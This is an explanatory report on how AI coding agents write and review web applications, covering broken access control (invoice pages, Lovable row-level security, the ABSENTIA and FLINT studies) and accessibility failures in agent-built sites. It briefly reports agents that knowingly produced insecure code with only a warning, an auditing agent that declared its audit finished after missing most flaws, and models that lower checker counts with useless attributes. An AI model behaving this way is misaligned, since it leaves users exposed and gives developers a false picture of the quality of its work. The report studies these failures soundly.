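A scanner, or static analysis tool, searches code for known kinds of fault without running it. Two common ones, CodeQL and Semgrep, are much better suited to finding SQL injection. Suppose the shop lets customers search their invoices and pastes the search text straight into a database command. A customer can then type text that changes the command. A scanner can trace the path through the code from the search box to the database, using a list of the functions that read input and the functions that should never receive it unchecked. The same list works for any application that uses the same language and libraries.

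The invoice page has no such path. The same code would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices. Whether it is faulty also depends on the rest of the program, because another part might already limit each customer to their own records. A scanner could flag every search by number, but most of its warnings might be about safe pages.

Liu and colleagues define the fault as a mismatch between the policy and the code. For a request q, let P(q) be the decision that the policy calls for and C(q) the decision that the code makes. The application has an access-control flaw if, for at least one request,

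P(q) = deny and C(q) = allow

The opposite mismatch, where the policy allows a request and the code denies it, locks out a legitimate user. A tool can work out from the code which requests the code allows. It is harder to work out which requests the policy allows, because organisations rarely write their policies down in full.

A reviewing model can sometimes infer P, because the invoice records include an account number and a neighbouring page may already check it. This gives the model more evidence than it has for the shop's rule about second approvals.

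### How common the fault is in vibe-coded applications

In vibe coding, someone describes an application to an AI agent and uses the result without reading much of the code. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for projects with traces of two products, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept those in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90 percent of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, including 984 publicly accessible web applications. They picked 200 of those 984 at random.

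Two coding agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. After merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried it on the live site with a harmless request, which left 1,287. Two researchers then checked these independently and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

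Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0 percent) had at least one security flaw of any kind, including poor logging. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws (28.6 percent of the total), and it affected 64.0 percent of the applications. The researchers rated about four-fifths of these flaws as high or critical severity.

The method could have missed some flaws, especially because a Claude model audited code that Claude had often written. To check this, two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the results, and found nothing that the audits had missed. But the study has no comparison group of human-written applications, so it can't show that AI made the audited projects less secure. It also covers only open-source projects.

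Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5 percent of the flaws to security requirements the user's request did not mention. Another 9.3 percent arose when an agent applied a protection in one place but not others. In one project, the agent added a check for a valid key to a new group of routes and left 11 older ones open. A reviewer who read only that diff would see a correct new check.

The study does not establish whether an AI reviewed these applications before they went live, so the 91.0 percent does not measure how many flaws survive AI review. The researchers think human review was unlikely, because the typical project in their larger collection took about eight days from first commit to last. The audits show that AI reviewers can find many of these flaws when given detailed security instructions. About 56 percent of the 2,125 possible flaws turned out to be real.

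The researchers also tested ways of preventing the flaws. For 70 flaws of several kinds, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra to do the same task again. Each row of the table covers 210 attempts, and each later row differs from the first in one way.

| Set-up | Attempts in which the flaw came back (%) |
|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7 |
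| Request plus "review your changes" | 23.8 |
| Request plus "ready for production" | 11.0 |
| Added security instructions for the agent | 11.9 |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2 |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7 |

Telling the agent to review its own changes made almost no difference. For requirements that the request left out, the flaw came back in 16 of 66 attempts with or without that instruction, compared with 4 of 66 when the request asked for production-ready code. So a general phrase can help, although the reminder to write secure code in *Broken by Default* had little effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that the detailed request did worst because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement.

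Across all the set-ups tested, a flaw came back in 434 attempts. In 90 of these, the agent acknowledged the risk but still produced the insecure code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

### Exposures in applications built with AI

The best-documented case involves Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written descriptions. In many of these applications, the user's browser sends requests directly to the database, so rules in the database, called row-level security policies, must control which rows each person can read or change.

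Palmer (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-48757* that some live Lovable projects had policies "that don't match the business logic". An attacker could read personal data and credentials without logging in, and in some projects could also change data. The attacker needed only a key that was never meant to grant special access. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer dated the discovery to 20 March 2025 and explained that the rules in the browser often didn't match those in the database. For example, a page could show each customer only their own orders, while anyone who queried the database directly could read the whole table.

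This flaw has a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whose entry is reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that its customers accept responsibility for protecting their applications' data. But those customers may have chosen the service because they can't program.

During their audit, Deng and colleagues also found that broken access control on a healthcare provider's live site exposed a large amount of customer information. A separate flaw allowed an attacker to take full control of the server. It is not known whether an AI had reviewed this site or the affected Lovable projects, so neither case is evidence that an AI reviewer missed a flaw.

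### Searching an application one route at a time

ABSENTIA, Duarte and colleagues' system, looks for broken access control in source code. It first has a model work out how the application declares its routes, then uses that to list them all. For each route, an agent writes down what the route should guarantee, such as "an invoice is returned only to the account that owns it". The agent then looks for the code that enforces the guarantee and tries to describe a request that the application would accept but the guarantee forbids. If it can describe one, it reports the route to a person.

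The researchers tested ABSENTIA on the faulty and fixed versions of code for 30 published flaws from 25 open-source projects. They chose flaws published in 2025 or later because these were less likely to be in the model's training data. ABSENTIA found 19 of the flaws, and for 17 of those it correctly stopped reporting the flaw in the fixed version. CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep produced an average of 213 warnings per case.

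For comparison, the researchers asked an ordinary agent to audit each project without the list of routes. They also ran a version of ABSENTIA that went through the routes but did not write down guarantees. All three used the same openly available model, MiniMax-2.5.

| Method | Flaws found, out of 30 | Average reports per case | Reports that a second model confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6 |
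| One route at a time | 18 | 119 | 40.5 |
| One route at a time, with guarantees (ABSENTIA) | 19 | 77 | 50.8 |

Almost all of the improvement came from going through the routes one by one. The projects had a median of 220 routes, and the ordinary agent chose which code to read. It had up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 cases it stopped because it considered the audit finished. Most of its reports were correct, so a developer reading them would have had little reason to suspect how much it had missed.

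ABSENTIA's precision of 51 percent is less certain than its count of flaws found, because the precision figure depends on Claude Opus 4.8's judgements of whether the code supported each report in a sample. A security researcher who checked some of those reports without seeing Claude's answers confirmed 42 percent of ABSENTIA's and 43 percent of those from the version that did not write down guarantees. Writing down guarantees clearly reduced the number of reports, but may not have made them more accurate.

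Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes that it never listed. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but did not report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 flaws on the same routes, up from 19, a difference small enough to be chance. A full run cost a median of $44 and as much as $316, so a team would probably not repeat it for every small change. ABSENTIA can reuse results for routes that a change doesn't affect, but in the median case it could do so for only 37 percent of routes.

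### Checks that look right but restrict nothing

An application can check permissions and still check the wrong thing. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a business-intelligence platform. Its users can create access tokens, which let their programs use the platform. Before deleting a token, one function calls a permission library to check whether the user may delete it.

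The library bases its decision on a description of the token. The function builds that description from the number in the request and the identity of the user who sent it, without looking up the token's real owner. The description therefore always lists the requester as the owner, and the library always approves the request. The equivalent on the invoice page would be to check whether Ben may read an invoice that belongs to Ben, and then send him Ana's invoice.

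The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to find authorization flaws in this code, and it reported none. When they asked specifically whether anything restricted the deletion, its answer cited the permission check. That answer was wrong but sounded reassuring, unlike the answers to the pointed questions in @KatanaLarp's test.

To confirm the flaw, the researchers ran the platform themselves with two ordinary accounts. The platform blocked the first user from renewing the second user's token but let them delete it, and the token immediately stopped working.

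In the paper's own system, FLINT, the model lists the data that a route reads or changes and the checks it identifies as protecting that data, but it doesn't decide whether the route is safe. A conventional program then traces where each value in a check comes from and determines whether a failed check stops the request in time. If the program can't confirm the check, FLINT continues to treat the route as suspect. For the token function, the program found that nothing in the description came from the stored token, so it rejected the check.

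Yang and colleagues compared FLINT with other methods on 69 functions from 35 projects, using the versions of each function from before and after a public fix. A method distinguished the two versions if it flagged only the faulty one. Every method in the table except Semgrep used the same DeepSeek model. The percentages are averages over the projects.

| Method | Faulty versions flagged (%) | Fixed versions flagged (%) | Pairs told apart (%) |
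|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 17.1 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Model given selected code | 46.7 | 11.1 | 36.7 |
| FLINT | 85.2 | 27.2 | 62.8 |
| Codex | 97.1 | 22.9 | 74.3 |
| Claude Code | 91.9 | 12.3 | 79.6 |

FLINT did much better than simply asking the model, but the two coding agents, which could search the whole project, did better still. Both also found the token flaw. The same model succeeded when it could explore the code, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain its original failure. The researchers developed FLINT while running it on these test sets, so it may do worse on other projects.

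The agents' success seems to contradict Duarte and colleagues, whose ordinary agent found only 3 of 30 flaws. The models differed, but Yang and colleagues also told their agents which function to examine, whereas Duarte and colleagues asked theirs to search an entire application. An agent may be fairly good at judging a route but poor at choosing which ones to examine. In code review, the reviewer sees the invoice page when a pull request adds it, but has little reason to look at it when a pull request changes something else, even if the page has been faulty for months.

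In their wider search, Yang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and confirmed each one with a working attack. In 41 cases the code checked the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check. A reviewer who only confirms that a check exists would miss many of these flaws. One flaw was in a commerce platform that lets some employees manage customer accounts. The code checked for that permission but then looked up the account among all users, not just customers, so one of these employees could change an administrator's email address and reset the password. The model had classified this code as safe, but FLINT kept the finding in the report.

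Because of this caution, FLINT reports many problems that are minor or not real. On five complete applications, it reported a definite problem in 49 percent of the functions that handle requests. The researchers read the 24 findings in its most confident group and judged 8 to be real or plausible, 7 to have little impact and 9 to be mistaken.

These studies show how well AI can find broken access control in code, whoever wrote it. They don't measure how often an AI writer and an AI reviewer miss the same flaw, because they don't compare reviewers on code from known models.

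### Repairing a known flaw

Once someone has found and described a flaw, models are much more useful. Liu and colleagues collected 46 published access-control flaws from six web applications, including software for medical records and cloud storage. They gave each model a description of the flaw and the steps for exploiting it, but not the code for an attack. (They call their collection BAC-Bench, which is also the name of ABSENTIA's test set.)

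A repair succeeded if it blocked the attack and still let legitimate users do what they were entitled to do. Each model tried to repair each flaw three times.

| Set-up | Successful repairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Eight models, one reply each | 37.7 |
| The same models, with error messages if a patch could not be applied | 51.2 |
| The same models, also able to request files | 66.0 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 77.9 |

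Much of the initial failure had little to do with security. Of the patches written in a single reply, 37.5 percent could not be applied, often because the model had miscounted lines. Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 30.4 percent of the flaws in a single reply, 75.4 percent with error messages and access to files, and 79.0 percent when it ran inside Claude Code.

Missing context caused other failures. In XWiki, a program for shared documents, one model had to stop users from reactivating accounts that an administrator had disabled. Its patch looked for a field called "disabled", but XWiki stores this status in a field called "active". The model had not received the file that defined this field.

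The agents still failed in more than a fifth of their attempts, even with the flaw identified. The success rates may also overstate how well the agents would repair new flaws. The researchers cut off network access, but some of the flaws date from 2021 or 2022, so the official fixes may have been in the models' training data. However, at least one repair went beyond the official fix and closed a second flaw that nobody had noticed for more than three years.

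### Testing with several users and roles

Liu and colleagues wrote their own tests because a project's existing suite rarely covers the functions and roles involved in an access-control flaw. To test whether one user can read another's data, they put a long random marker in the first user's record, then log in as the second user and request that record. If the marker appears in the response, the second user has seen the data. To test whether a user can make unauthorized changes, they check the database after the attempt, because the response often doesn't show whether the change went through. The same method would work for a team testing new code.

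For the invoices, a team could start by writing down the policy as a grid. In this invented version, invoices are final once the shop has issued them, unless an accountant corrects them:

| | Read | Correct | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor who has not logged in | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Customer who owns the invoice | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Another customer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
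| Accountant | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

Each cell is a test, and the word in it is the expected result. The faulty invoice page fails the test in which another customer tries to read the invoice. Testing the permitted requests also catches a fix that locks out the owner. The grid doesn't cover individual fields, so the team would also need to list the fields each role may receive and check that the response contains no others.

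Every operation needs its own access tests. Yang and colleagues found that an add-on for Mattermost, a workplace chat program, checked who owned a comment before deleting it but not before restoring it, so tests of deletion alone would have passed.

An agent can turn a completed grid into tests quickly, but somebody at the shop has to decide whether accountants may delete an invoice.

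## Interfaces that disabled people cannot use

A web page can be unusable for someone who can't operate a mouse. Many such people use the Tab key to move from one control to the next, and press Enter or the space bar to activate a control. Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. Screen readers take the name and type of each item from the page's code, so they don't identify an item as a button if it only looks like one.

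The main standard for web accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. It consists of numbered success criteria, such as 2.1.1 Keyboard, which requires a page's functions to work from a keyboard. Each criterion has a level, from A (the minimum) to AAA. Laws in the United States and the European Union require many websites to be accessible. For the shop, accessibility is a business rule, but the standard is published, and a model's training data almost certainly included it.

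### A button that works only with a mouse

Suppose the coding agent writes the shop's refund button like this:

```html
<div class="button" onclick="refund()">Refund</div>
```

A `div` is a generic container. The `class` gives it the colours and shape of a button, and `onclick` runs the refund function when someone clicks it. HTML, the language of web pages, also has a real button:

```html
<button onclick="refund()">Refund</button>
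```

With the right styling, the two look identical. Both pass a test script that finds the word "Refund", clicks it and checks for the payment, and the test coverage is the same.

The `div` fails two level A criteria. The Tab key skips it, so an employee who can't use a mouse can't issue a refund (2.1.1 Keyboard). A screen reader reads out "Refund" but doesn't say that it's a button, so a blind employee may take the word for a heading (4.1.2 Name, Role, Value).

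An agent asked to fix this might add attributes to the `div` instead of replacing it. The attribute `role="button"` makes screen readers announce it as a button, and `tabindex="0"` lets users reach it with the Tab key.

| Version | Click works | Tab reaches it | Enter works | Announced as a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `div` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `div` with `role` | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| `div` with `role` and `tabindex` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
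| `button` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third version may be the most confusing, because the screen reader announces a button but pressing Enter does nothing. The click test passes on all four versions, but a test that presses Tab until it reaches a button named "Refund" and then presses Enter passes only on the fourth.

### Ninety websites built by coding agents

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents produce when the request describes a site's features and leaves accessibility to the agent. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode built 90 websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen-3.8-Max.

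Scripts then used each site as a visitor would, such as by creating a recipe, and saved the page at several points because some faults appear only after a form opens. Three programs checked the saved pages against fixed rules.

The sites worked well by ordinary standards, and 80 of the 90 passed every functional test. None was free of accessibility violations. The average site had 80.43 elements with a violation and broke 3.61 different criteria, yet it scored 88.33 out of 100 for accessibility. These were the most common failures:

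| Criterion | What it requires | Sites that broke it | Average elements affected on those sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | Text stands out from its background | 90 | 62.7 |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | Software can read each control's name and type | 58 | 14.9 |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | The code reflects the visible structure | 37 | 5.4 |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | A control's name in the code includes its visible words | 36 | 8.7 |
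| 3.1.1 Language of Page | The code states the page's language | 29 | 1.0 |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | Functions work from a keyboard | 22 | 1.3 |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | Images and charts have a text alternative | 21 | 7.0 |

Most of the 80 elements failed because of poor colour contrast. Agents tended to reuse one pale colour for dates, helper text and secondary buttons, so one style choice could cause dozens of violations. Other faults varied by project. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels. One catalogue had a button that displayed "EpochHistory, in context" but was named "Go to course catalog" in its code. Someone using voice control might say the words on the screen and get no response.

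Most of the keyboard failures were scrollable areas that a keyboard user could not scroll. The checkers probably missed other keyboard problems, because they examined saved pages and did not press any keys.

### How a high score can hide many violations

The accessibility score averages two shares and subtracts the result from 100 percent:

score = 100 × (1 − (P + B) / 2)

P is the share of the site's elements that have a violation, and B is the share of the checkers' criteria that the site breaks. Suppose 80 of a site's 600 elements have a violation, and the site breaks 4 of 40 criteria. P is 13.3 percent, B is 10 percent and the score is 88.3, almost exactly the average in the study.

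If a developer adds 600 decorative elements to this site, P halves and the score rises to 91.7, although visitors still encounter the same 80 faults. For this reason, WebAIM (2025), an organisation that surveys web accessibility every year, focuses on the number of errors per page.

The score also does not reflect how much a fault matters. If the site's only fault were a `div` in place of the "Place order" button, the site would have one faulty element, two broken criteria and a score of 97.4, even though a customer using a keyboard could not buy anything. If the checkers missed the `div`, the site would score 100.

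Three blind testers each tried the same three sites, one from each project, and reported the problems they met:

| Site | Elements flagged by the checkers | Problems reported by each tester |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 |

The travel journal had the most flagged elements but gave the testers the least trouble. This may be because low contrast, the most common violation, doesn't affect someone listening to a screen reader. On the meal planner, one tester reported ten problems where the checkers had found only two broken criteria. Huq and colleagues give the number of problems but don't list them, so it is unclear which ones the checkers missed.

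### Agents, models and added instructions

The choice of agent made no clear difference, with average scores between 88.9 and 89.9. More reasoning effort did not clearly help either, with high effort averaging 89.5 and low effort 88.1. The choice of model did matter, with scores ranging from 84.8 for GPT-5.6-Sol to 92.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. However, this ranking is based on nine sites per model, and the best and worst of three runs with the same set-up differed by 6.6 points on average.

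The models evidently knew about accessibility. It came up in their reasoning for 39 of the 81 sites where that reasoning was readable, but the agent did not run an accessibility check in any of the 90 cases. Similarly, models could explain some coding faults when asked but did not raise them in an open review.

The researchers then rebuilt 24 of the sites with each of two Skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that an agent can use when a task requires them. One covered accessibility in general, and the other included scripts that measure contrast.

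| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with a contrast violation (%) | 12.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Functional correctness (%) | 97.4 | 78.4 | 94.3 |

Both Skills raised the average score, but no site became free of violations, and five of the 24 scored lower with the general Skill than without it. The general Skill also damaged the sites' functions considerably, especially in the meal planners, where correctness fell from 93 to 62.5 percent. Some of its repairs caused new accessibility faults. Agents gave controls longer, more descriptive names in the code, but these names left out the words visible on screen, the fault that affects people who use voice control.

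The blind testers reported 38 problems on the three original sites and 32 on the versions built with the general Skill. The improvement and the test were both small, and one tester had slightly more trouble with the new versions. Even with the general Skill's instructions, agents ran an explicit accessibility check in only 11 of 24 cases.

### How human-written pages compare

The web was largely inaccessible before coding agents existed. WebAIM checks the home pages of a million leading websites each year, and in 2019 its checker found WCAG failures on 97.8 percent of them. The figure had fallen to 94.8 percent by 2025 but rose to 95.9 percent in 2026, according to Ott's *this still not for everyone*. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1. Online shops do worse than most sites, averaging 71 errors per home page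 in the 2025 survey.

The survey doesn't separate human-written pages from AI-written ones, so it can't show how much AI contributed to the recent rise. WebAIM attributes much of the rise to pages becoming more complex, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. The average home page now has 1,437 elements, 22.5 percent more than a year earlier.

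These figures work out to about one error for every 26 elements, or 4 percent, compared with violations on roughly 14 percent of elements in the agent-built sites. The two rates were measured differently, so the gap does not show that AI makes pages more than three times worse. WebAIM runs one checker on a home page as it first loads and reports only errors that are very likely to be real. Huq and colleagues combined three checkers and followed each site through several pages and forms.

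*Human or LLM?* (2025) compared models with human developers more directly, but used older models. The models did better on basic requirements such as contrast and text alternatives, but worse on ARIA, the set of attributes, including `role`, that describe elements to screen readers and similar software. Models can be better than people at contrast and still fail on every site, because most people's pages fail too. In the 2025 survey, 79.1 percent of home pages had text with too little contrast.

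### What automated checkers can decide

A rule-based checker is reliable when a question has a definite answer in the page's code or colours. For contrast, WCAG uses the brightness of the lighter colour, L₁, and the darker one, L₂, on a scale from 0 to 1:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

White has a brightness of 1 and a medium grey (#888888) about 0.25, so grey text on a white page has a contrast ratio of about 3.5. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5 to meet level AA, and the checker can report a violation without any information about what the text is for.

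*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) distinguishes syntactic violations, such as an image with no text alternative, from semantic ones, such as a photograph whose text alternative is just "image". Semantic violations are harder to detect, because a rule can reject the word "image" but can't determine whether "red running shoes" describes the shoes in the picture. Behaviour is also hard to check, because a checker has to operate the page to find out where the keyboard focus goes when a window closes.

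*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared automated methods with expert audits of 11 scholarly websites. The experts had reported 78 cases in which a page failed an accessibility criterion.

| Method | Reported cases found (%) | Findings that matched a reported case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| axe-core, a widely used rule-based checker | 36 | 90 |
| Model given a screenshot and a description of the page's elements | 67 | 61 |
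| AI agents that operate the page | 86 | 56 |

The rule-based checker found about a third of the cases, but few of its reports were unsupported. The precision of the other two methods may be higher than measured, because the experts did not report every fault and some unmatched findings could be real. The first two methods both missed ten cases in which a keyboard user could not operate part of a page or leave it, and the agents found nine of those.

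*InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on ten accessibility criteria that often need manual testing, including Keyboard and Focus Order. The best combination of rules from 11 checkers found only 33.5 percent of the violations in the test cases, and 30.3 percent of its reports were false. Three checkers based on language models found roughly 30 to 50 percent of them. These checkers missed violations mainly because their instructions did not cover the fault or they had not collected enough evidence from the page. Mistakes by the model itself caused only a small share of the errors.

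The researchers' own system presses keys, follows the focus and records what changes. On 197 cases from real web pages, it found 79.0 percent of the violations, and 93.1 percent of its reports were correct. The best existing model-based checker found 44.4 percent of the violations. The comparison favours the new system somewhat, since its developers designed it around these ten criteria. But general-purpose agents also found more violations and raised fewer false alarms when given the same tools.

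This suggests a limit on ordinary code review. A reviewing model can flag `<div onclick="refund()">` in a diff, but it can't observe where the focus goes unless it runs the page.

### What models find and repair

Most research on models and accessibility concerns tasks a model can do from text alone. In *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, Aljedaani and Mollik (2026) reviewed 33 studies (38 according to the abstract) and found that most covered tasks involving text and clearly marked structure, such as writing text alternatives. Only three used agents, and few involved people with disabilities in judging the results.

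AccessGuru combines a rule-based checker with a language model that looks for semantic violations and writes the corrections. In one example, it replaces the text alternative "image" with a description of a woman reading a vitamin label in a pharmacy. It reduced a score for the number and severity of violations by up to 84 percent, compared with at most 50 percent for earlier methods. On 55 violations that human developers also corrected, its corrections were on average 77 percent similar to theirs.

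Whole pages are harder to repair. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K2.5 edited 331 faulty pages. It improved 80.2 percent of them and cut the average number of violations from 3.98 to 1.7, but fully repaired fewer than 26 percent. Letting the model refine its repairs in several rounds raised the cost by 52 percent without improving them. The researchers removed scripts and style sheets before giving the model the pages, which may explain why it was much worse at detecting layout faults such as poor contrast than at detecting semantic ones.

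Many studies of accessibility repair count violations with a rule-based checker such as axe-core. A model can lower the count by adding an attribute with useless text, so a lower count doesn't prove that a page has become easier to use.

### Accessibility lost when an agent edits a page

An agent can also make an accessible page less accessible. If a developer asks it to make the refund form more compact, it might delete the label "Amount" and put the word inside the empty field as a hint, which disappears when someone starts typing. It might also make the remaining text a paler grey, or rearrange the buttons so that the Tab key moves through them in a confusing order.

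There is little published evidence on such losses. Huq and colleagues had each site built from a single request and leave follow-up requests to future research. The repair studies use existing pages, but they ask the model to improve accessibility, whereas most edits have another purpose. There also seems to be no published test of whether AI reviewers notice when a change removes a label, disrupts the focus order or reduces the contrast.

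The repair studies show that models often change more than the task requires. About 30 percent of the patches in Oyelayo and colleagues' experiment altered the structure of the page. *WebAccessVL* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 reduced violations from 5.34 to 1.68 per page, but only 0.5 percent of its pages closely resembled a version that a person had corrected while preserving the design. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task left 0.211 violations per page and preserved the design in 90 percent of cases. A change in appearance is not itself an accessibility fault, but a model that rewrites most of a page has many chances to accidentally remove a label.

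Some of these losses would be much easier for a reviewer to see than others. A deleted label appears in the diff as a removed line. A paler grey appears only as a new colour code, and the background colour may be set in another file. Lost focus may leave no obvious trace, particularly in single-page applications, which replace parts of the page without loading a new one. *Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation* (2026) points out that static analysis of HTML files can't reliably capture such behaviour. For example, when an employee closes the refund window, the focus should return to the button that opened it. If an edit breaks this, someone using a keyboard may have to start again from the top of the page.

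A team could look for such losses by recording each control's name, type and place in the Tab key order before and after every change. A contrast check on both versions would catch the paler grey. Researchers could use the same records to test AI reviewers, by giving them a mix of harmless changes and changes known to have removed a label or broken the focus order.
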